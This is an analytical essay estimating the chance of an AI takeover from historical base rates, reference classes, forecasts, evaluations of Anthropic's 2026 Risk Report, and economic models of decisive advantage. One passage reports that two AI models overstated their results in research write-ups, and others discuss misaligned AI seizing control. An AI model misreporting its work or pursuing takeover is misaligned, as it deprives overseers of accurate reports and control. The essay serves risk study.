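If every attempt has failed, the observed success rate is zero, whether there was one attempt or a thousand. But one failure doesn't prove that success is impossible. To get a more sensible estimate, statisticians start with a prior, a set of beliefs about the success rate before any attempts, and update it with the results.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed at the start that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, his rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

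(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no successes in *n* attempts, this chance is 1/(*n* + 2), as if the record included one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The Jeffreys prior adds only half of each, so the chance becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1). It gives more weight to success rates near 0 or 100 percent, which makes sense if one thinks attempts of this kind are either nearly hopeless or nearly certain to work.

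| Failed attempts | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Success rate at which so many failures would be a 1-in-100 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.3% |

The last column is 1 − 0.01<sup>1/*n*</sup> and doesn't depend on a prior. It shows how little ten failures can rule out. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, ten in a row would still fail almost 2 percent of the time.

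The two rules give answers that differ by a factor of about two, but going from ten attempts to 200 changes either answer by a factor of at least 16. So the number of attempts one counts matters much more than which rule one uses.

These odds are also for a single attempt. By Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts after *n* failures is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 50 failures, that is 2 percent for one more attempt but 16 percent for ten more. Estimating the total risk therefore requires knowing roughly how many attempts AI systems will make, which can't be inferred from the history of empires.

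### How many attempts should count?

Taagepera's data include 78 major polities that had already risen and fallen. If each counts as a failed attempt to rule the world, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1.3 percent chance of success, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 0.6 percent. But most of the 78 could not reach the whole world, and some states that could, including Britain and the United States, never tried to rule it.

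A strict count might therefore leave about three attempts, for which Laplace's rule gives 20 percent and the Jeffreys prior 12.5 percent. These figures mostly reflect the priors, because both rules give 50 percent with no attempts, and three failures don't move them very far from that.

The attempts were also not independent, since the same obstacles stopped many different rulers. Statisticians sometimes make a rough correction for this. If any two attempts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* attempts are worth about as much as

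*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 attempts are worth 8.5 and 200 are worth 9.6. However many one adds, the total never exceeds ten, and the estimate from Laplace's rule stays at about 8 percent or more. Nobody knows the real correlation between bids for world power, so this is only an illustration of how a long list of empires can contain fewer tests than it seems to.

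Counting everyone who ever hoped to rule the world would bring the odds close to zero, but most of them had so little power that their failures are poor evidence about a highly capable AI.

Counting about ten cases seems easier to defend than counting 200, because most of the extra cases add little information. With about ten, the odds of a takeover are roughly 5 to 8 percent for an actor with the same strengths and weaknesses as past contenders.

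An AI would have different strengths and weaknesses from past rulers, so a forecaster would adjust this figure. Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting the odds. After 50 failures, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1 to 51. If a forecaster thinks these differences multiply the odds of success by five, the odds become 5 to 51, a probability of about 9 percent. The same multiplier gives 31 percent after ten failures and 2 percent after 200, so the base rate still matters, though the choice of multiplier is a matter of judgement.

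The odds are much higher for more limited conquests. Four of the twelve Spanish expeditions to the American mainland succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives the next such expedition a 36 percent chance of success, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 35 percent. The two rules nearly agree here because the record contains some successes. But none of these conquests gave anyone control of the world, so 36 percent is at most an estimate for an early stage of a takeover.

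### Other precedents for advanced AI

Past contenders for world power are only one reference class to which superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might belong, and Freitas-Groff looked for others. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and superhuman AGI would do such tasks better than people.

For each class, Freitas-Groff estimated how often something like extinction had followed, how large a share of resources the newcomer had taken, or both. He made separate estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole future. He then averaged the estimates for each period, giving more weight to those he found more credible. The table shows his averages for the first fifty years.

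| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources taken |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | not estimated |

The 14 percent for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff admits is quite different from a share of resources. He also has little confidence in the extinction figure for current AI systems, because so few people have died in AI incidents that there is almost nothing to extrapolate from.

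Combining the classes in various ways, he estimates the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. His estimates for the share of resources under AI control range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages from about 16 to 26 percent. He describes the work as rough and doesn't recommend treating these figures as final.

Freitas-Groff expects the total existential risk, which includes humanity permanently losing control of its future, to lie somewhere between the two ranges. That could mean anything from well under 1 percent to tens of percent. He places it there because neither range estimates the chance of an AI takeover. His measure of control would count AI systems that ran a fifth of the economy exactly as their owners wished, even though humans would still be in charge. Extinction is too narrow a measure, because an AI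 could take over and leave people alive.

**Past inventions.** Freitas-Groff picked out from a list of historic inventions those he could imagine leading to something like human extinction. None of them had caused it, so he applied the Jeffreys prior. Counting ten broad categories of invention gives a 4.5 percent chance of extinction within ten years of a new one, while counting about 90 individual inventions gives 0.5 percent. The result depends on the number of cases here too, and there is no obvious way to decide whether, say, two kinds of bomb are one invention or two.

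He thinks these figures are probably too high, because they start from a 50 percent chance and ignore that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. But they also treat AI as an average invention.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that kill 10 percent are about a tenth as common, which gives a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and new technologies did not directly cause any of them. Steinhardt accepts that this should lower the estimate for AI, and he asks which features set AI apart from earlier technologies.

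But AI resembles some causes of past catastrophes. Like a new pathogen, it can copy itself and adapt, and like an army, it may be able to coordinate and seek power. Steinhardt therefore expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent. His figures are for mass deaths rather than a takeover, and either could happen without the other.

A government or a large company combines the work of many minds and can do things no individual can. If that makes it a superhuman agent, such agents have already taken over a good deal of the world. Freitas-Groff reports that government spending equals 44 percent of economic output in the United States and that corporations own more than half of the world's assets. Nearly everyone is a citizen of some state.

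States gained this position over individuals although no single state ever came to rule the rest. AI systems could likewise gain a great deal of power as a group without any one of them dominating the world. But states and companies consist of people and often act for them. For example, a government that collects taxes and pays them out as pensions hasn't taken that money away from humanity. Freitas-Groff therefore gives the class less weight than the comparison with new species.

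### Why the rise of humans gives a different answer

Humans are the clearest example of a newcomer that gained control over nearly all other species. According to the figures Freitas-Groff uses, half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct between about 38,000 and 2,000 BC, shortly after humans reached them. Humans now use about half of the world's land.

If this counts as one success in one attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next highly intelligent newcomer will do the same. But humans may be unusual even among intelligent species. Other apes have large brains and use tools, yet Freitas-Groff knows of none that drove other species to extinction, so he also divides the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. This lowers the 50 percent extinction rate to 6 percent and 0.1 percent, respectively.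 He quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

These estimates are further apart than his averages show. The ordinary average puts a new species' share of resources at 6 percent over fifty years, mainly because of the large human figures. A geometric average, which gives much more weight to very small values, puts it at 0.014 percent, about 400 times lower. The risk suggested by the human precedent could therefore be serious or almost zero, depending on whether AI would be more like humans or like an average ape.

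The odds also depend on speed, because humans took tens of thousands of years to gain this control. A newcomer that slow would achieve almost nothing in fifty years. Freitas-Groff also considers measuring time in computations instead of years, and assumes that by this measure AI would repeat the whole human expansion within fifty years. He gives each measure half the weight, so his fifty-year estimate is 6 percent, half of his long-run estimate of 12 percent. The even split is a guess, and a different split could easily halve or nearly double the result.

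Humans have dominated other animals more fully than empires have dominated other people. This is in large part because an empire's rivals were also human and could copy its weapons, form alliances or organise a revolt, none of which other animals could do. If an AI's advantage over people is like a strong state's advantage over a weaker one, the record of empires is the better guide. If it is more like our advantage over other animals, most of the limits on empires would not apply.

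Humans also didn't need a single leader to take control of most of the places where other animals lived. No person or tribe ever ruled all the others, and human groups fought one another throughout. This precedent is therefore evidence about what many AIs could do as a group, whether or not they cooperated.

Neanderthals may be a closer comparison than mammoths, because they made tools and hunted many of the same animals as our ancestors. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe. But scientists disagree about how much competition, climate and interbreeding each contributed, so it is hard to count the case as a takeover.

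The comparison with animals may exaggerate the risk, since people design AI systems and can test and change them, while no animal designed humans. Freitas-Groff mentions this but thinks the species estimates are, if anything, too low, because an AI might become far more intelligent than humans and keep improving itself.

Steinhardt points out that most predators do not wipe out their prey, because as prey become rare, the predators starve and the prey recover. Humans could hunt a species to extinction because they had plenty of other food. Similarly, an AI could do without people if it had robots to run its power stations and chip factories, but not if it needed people for that work.

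Large mammals in Africa also survived better than those in Australia and the Americas, which Steinhardt attributes to their long evolution alongside humans and human ancestors. People are getting used to AI while it is still fairly weak, which might give them a similar advantage. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, while AI is changing within months.

### Objections to using reference classes

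Freitas-Groff defends reference classes by pointing to research on forecasting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo used the term "outside view" for starting a forecast from similar past cases rather than the details of the case at hand. They argued that this approach is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

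This evidence comes from questions that forecasters could later check, such as how long a project would take. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems like these, where the new case has much the same causes as the old ones. He complains that people also use it to end arguments about unprecedented events. If someone explains how an AI could overcome the obstacles that stopped Napoleon, repeating that every conqueror has failed doesn't address the explanation. Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should only be the starting point for discussion.

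Another complaint is that this kind of forecasting turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's favourite class with one of its own. One person compares AI to past inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, and another compares it to the arrival of humans, which devastated mammoths.

Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and estimates from many classes can still show which answers are reasonable and what someone has to believe to reach a very high or low one. In his results, the more someone relies on humans' effect on animals, the more worried they should be.

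This reply is convincing about what the exercise is good for, but it doesn't make the result precise. The species and asteroid estimates of extinction differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the average depends heavily on how Freitas-Groff weighted them. Someone with different intuitions could get a very different answer from the same data. The classes are more useful for finding where two people disagree, which may be about how large a lead AI will have over humans.

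**Selection effects.** A record of survival can be misleading because nobody is left to record an extinction. If 100 planets like ours had each faced a 50 percent chance of losing their whole population in the past century, historians on the 50 or so that survived would find no such loss in their records. Freitas-Groff notes that this effect could make natural threats look less dangerous than they are.

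The record of failed world rulers mostly avoids this problem. If each of the 100 planets instead had a 50 percent chance of falling under one ruler, nearly all would still have historians, and about half of those historians would live under a world government. We don't live under one, which is evidence that conquering the world is hard, or at least that few people with the means have tried.

A weaker selection effect may remain. A world dictator might have banned the research that led to modern computers, seeing it as a threat to the regime. People living in a time of advanced AI would then be less likely to find a world ruler in their past, even if such rulers were fairly common elsewhere. This is speculative, and it should distort the record much less than extinction would.

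### How forecasters and evaluators judge the risk

Most published forecasts are about extinction or existential risk in general, so they are hard to compare with a base rate for takeovers. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and about 0.4 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions.

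Some recent estimates are higher. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) tentatively puts the existential risk from misaligned AI above 10 percent, even if every AI that developers build does roughly what they and its users intend in the vast majority of situations. On this view, the danger comes from the rare exceptions, though RohanS gave a 20 percent chance of changing their mind within six months. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion and thought most of the risk came from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals.

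Each of these forecasts is compatible with some reasonable way of counting failed bids for world power, but that supports them only weakly, because the counts allow such a wide range of odds. The forecasts also differ by a factor of more than 20, and nobody can check yet which is right.

Evidence about AI systems themselves could narrow the range, but there isn't much of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. She writes that researchers have no settled way to tell whether a powerful AI would try to seize control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on companies' alignment tests. She also thinks it is hard to set an upper limit on the risk with confidence, even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI could suddenly become strong enough to topple states.

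AI companies nevertheless have to judge how risky their own models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It gives several reasons, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

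METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

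The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models of July 2026 lacked the means for a takeover. That leaves open how a more capable model would behave. The historical base rate, by contrast, reflects both means and willingness, but only in human rulers. A person could accept METR's conclusion about 2026 and still think a takeover fairly likely later.

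METR's conclusion could also go out of date quickly. Anthropic says one limitation of its own argument is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

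## Could a lead in AI grow where earlier leads eroded?

A lead in AI could grow if AI makes larger economies grow faster than smaller ones and rivals cannot copy the leader's technology quickly enough to keep up. Researchers disagree about both conditions. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, and no company had a monopoly on advanced AI. But if progress speeds up enough, a few months' lead could matter as much as a lead of decades once did.

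### How faster growth could widen a gap

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size, so if one economy is eight times as large as the other today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could let a leading country keep extending its lead. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take about 20 years to grow up. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend that output on more chips and machines, which would do the work of extra workers and produce still more output. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't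 expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that is 50 percent larger also grows 50 percent faster. Output heads towards infinity as *t* approaches 1/(*kY*<sub>0</sub>), and the larger economy reaches that limit first. No real economy could get there, so the equation can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits.

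Suppose a leader starts with 60 percent of world output and everyone else has 40. The leader reaches its limit at *t* = 1/(60*k*). Nine tenths of the way to that time, at *t* = 0.015/*k*, the leader's output is 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the others' is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. The leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent.

| Leader's progress towards its limit | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
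|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Nine tenths | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 percent | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The other countries keep getting richer and fall behind only in relative terms. Most of the rise in the leader's share comes late. Its economy doubles before its share has risen by seven percentage points, so a short burst of superexponential growth would not produce dominance. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to account for nearly all of it. He finds it plausible that doubling times could one day fall to weeks.

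### Why size alone would not be enough

Because countries trade, the larger trading bloc should grow faster, regardless of which country is largest. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc producing 75 percent, and by the time this bloc was nine tenths of the way to its limit, the American share would have fallen below 5 percent. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

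He thinks the leader in AI could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, because eight times the American share of 25 percent would be 200 percent. The ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73 percent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

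No country makes everything it needs, however. Many countries contribute to the supply chain for advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the United States would struggle to replace. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the total would keep the same share, and could outgrow the others once it recovered. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

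This answer depends on the damage being about equal. If a leader with 60 of the world's 100 units of output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost one third of theirs, the leader would have 20 units left and the others about 27. The former leader would then be the smaller bloc and would fall further behind.

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than trade or supply chains. The leader has to invent new technology, but others can copy it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. He also gives recent examples from AI. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Rivals can also train models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and take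 apart any chip or robot they can buy.

A government could try to stop its AI from spreading by banning sales abroad, but its own companies would lose a lot of money. AI can do mental work, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany. Davidson thinks the leading country could stop most of this diffusion only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, building on existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

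Members of a bloc that outgrows the rest might worry about the precedent it sets. If 51 of 100 equally rich people exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. People who expect this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts the worry would stop them. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

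A country that outgrew the world this way might still lose its lead, because its growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology and other countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

He explicitly leaves out military responses. This is a large omission, because other governments would see one country approaching half of world output and might not wait to find out whether it could go further.

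### Could a single company do it?

Davidson considers this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to acquire more factories, machines, robots and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. If its robots and factories could build copies of themselves fast enough to double every month, it would have

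$1 trillion × 2<sup>9</sup> = $512 trillion.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI is about one year, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that the starting point should be after AI has rapidly improved its own software, which would make very fast doubling more plausible.

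The company would have one advantage over a country, since its managers could refuse any sale that helped competitors. But to build more industry than any state has, it would need its government to allow the expansion, or at least not stop it, and governments would have an obvious military reason to intervene.

### When feedback outruns diffusion

Davidson treats diffusion as something the leader either blocks or does not. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma instead models diffusion and growth together to see which is stronger.

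The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in the quality of their AI, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and power they have to run it. The leader begins with a temporary advantage in all three. Once this advantage has faded, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* (both measured in logarithms) change at the rates

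d*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>*x*</sub>*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>*z*</sub>*z*.

Each λ is the rate at which one gap would grow by itself. It is negative if the follower tends to catch up, and a λ of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years. β measures how much the technology improves with wider use, as developers learn from running AI at scale. ρ measures how much use increases when the technology improves.

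If both λs are negative, the gaps grow when

βρ > λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub>.

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader can therefore pull away without self-improving AI, even while its technology is still spreading to the follower.

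A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because a richer bloc can afford to build more chip factories and data centres. Whether the lead grows then depends on how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware and how much it learns from the extra use.

If better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research enough, λ<sub>*x*</sub> becomes positive. The technology gap then grows faster as it gets larger, and ordinary catching up in the model does not close it.

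### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years, and the leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. The table averages his results for economies where investment responds quickly and those where it responds slowly.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income 100 times the follower's |
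|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The gap closed in 21 percent of the simulations. Sytsma counts the other 79 percent as cases of decisive economic advantage, in which the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. But in 28 percent of the simulations the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, a much smaller lead than many countries have over their neighbours today. The remaining 51 percent had a hundredfold gap. To open a gap that large from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for two decades.

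A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed how often it closed. The strength of the feedback mostly determined whether a lead lasted.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ<sub>*x*</sub> uniformly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap fed itself in about five eighths of the simulations. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. By these figures, roughly 78 percent of the runs with a self-feeding technology gap ended in a hundredfold difference, but only about 5 percent of the others did. Someone who doubts that AI research will feed on itself in this way should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the table shows. The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on two guesses, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up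 to itself.

The same difference determines how well a follower can respond. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and hardware expansion, starting when the leader was already five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without a self-feeding technology gap, but in only 6 percent of those with one. Acting earlier helped in both kinds of case.

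Sytsma's assumptions limit what these results mean for an AI takeover. He assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task, though he shows in an appendix that a lasting lead is still possible if it can't. He also assumes that developers can deploy AGI reliably, with no misuse, misalignment or loss of control, so the winner in his model is always a bloc of people whose AI obeys them. A misaligned AI could benefit from such a lead only by later taking over the economy that had gained it.

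The model also keeps the strength of each effect constant, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the leader pulled further ahead, the gap would stop growing at some very large but finite size. The model also leaves out alliances, and income does not automatically bring control. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to a nuclear-armed Russia.

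### Could gradual progress still give one project a decisive lead?

Some researchers expect no decisive lead in AI because they expect progress to be continuous, with many projects improving at once and copying one another. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this picture for the sake of argument and assumed, following Paul Christiano, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

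Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals, but if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about 4 months and 3 years. A technology project can plausibly get that far ahead.

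An AI project could widen its lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year that anyone can use, while the leading project makes 12 more and its nearest rival makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. After three years the leader can use 336 innovations and the rival 330. The leader's advantage has grown from two innovations after the first year to six, although it made only 12 for every 100 the world published.

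For a lead in AI to grow, the leading project would have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. Although Soviet spies worked inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. An AI project could also survive for years on investors' money without selling anything that others could copy. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project would.

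In Kokotajlo's example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months as secrets get out. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but at the speeds he assumed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. Also, a navy from 30 years in the future would arrive with its ships already built, whereas an AI project with a lead in software would still have to build its weapons while its rivals were catching up.

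Christiano objected that companies earn money by letting others use their inventions and spend it on inventing more. A project that kept its inventions to itself would earn less, so it would fall behind projects that sold theirs. Kokotajlo replied that a government could pay for a secretive project out of taxes on the whole economy. But he later decided that his original argument contained a serious mistake, and that the more widely progress is shared among projects, the harder it is for one of them to gain a decisive advantage. He still thinks gradual progress could lead to such an advantage.

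Kokotajlo and Davidson have since debated how fast others could copy a leader's products. Kokotajlo argues that if one country's AI makes progress 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere will still take months or years to understand a new product, and it will be obsolete by then. Davidson answers that those engineers will have AI too, either their own or the leader's, and that copying should speed up along with inventing. They agree that a country with a large lead in AI could outgrow the others if nobody else had anything comparable, so their disagreement centers on how far behind the others are.

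### How large the gaps were in 2025 and 2026

Chinese models gained quickly on American models during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that they performed 6 percent below American models in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, though China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and may prefer figures that flatter China.

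Measured in time, the gap looks larger. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Mozilla estimate that puts the gap at four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Models improve so fast that a lead of a few months can amount to only a few percentage points on a test. Four months is a tiny lead by the standards of earlier technologies, but in a world moving 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, it would be worth about 33 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

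The leading American companies are also close to one another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21 percent. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5 percent, so the top score has doubled about every three months, and at that pace the gap between the two models is about three months of progress. OpenAI also has a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests of public models can't rule out a larger lead, because a company might keep its best models unreleased.

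Falling costs help followers match the leader's current abilities without necessarily closing the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate it falls by more than half in four months, so a company that can't afford the best performance today may be able to soon. But the leader's costs fall too, and it can use the savings to run more AI on its own research.

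American policy aims to slow this diffusion. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around earlier limits on chip exports. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months, and also mentions a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

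How much the restrictions matter depends on where Chinese progress comes from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models. If much of China's progress comes from these outside sources, a determined effort to block them could widen the gap a great deal. Chinese models would then also slow down if American ones did, since there would be less to copy.

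Chinese models gained on American models for most of 2026 even though the United States had restricted chip exports for years, which supports Davidson's view that diffusion is hard to stop. The November rule is a stronger test of that view, but it is too recent to have shown much effect. None of these measures concerns world output, and the American share of world output is still far below the half that Davidson's argument requires.

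### Can AI already speed up its own development?

Sytsma's results depend heavily on whether better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to widen its lead. Epoch AI tested part of this question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could invent one.

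This is evidence that AI could not yet replace the people who come up with new training methods. It is weaker evidence about the speed of research as a whole, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on programming and experiments without having the main idea. The test also covers only one problem, and companies released stronger models within weeks.

Even a large speed-up would not by itself make a lead grow. If AI helps every leading company equally, they all move faster and the gap between them in months may shrink. For λ<sub>*x*</sub> to be positive, the leading company or country must gain more from its AI than its rivals gain from theirs and from copying. The narrow gaps of 2026 show little sign of that so far, though self-reinforcing growth would also look unimpressive at first.

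### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not let one state pull far ahead. If they saw a state making a bid for sole control of highly advanced AI, they would fear that it might succeed and dominate everyone, or that it might lose control of its AI. They could respond by sabotaging the project, perhaps starting with spying and covert interference in training, then moving on to open cyberattacks, and finally bombing the data centres or their power stations.

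They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They think the great powers are already in this situation and want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on ways to inspect them.

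This would be a form of balancing that needs no alliance. One capable rival might be enough, so nobody would have to persuade several states to act together before it was too late.

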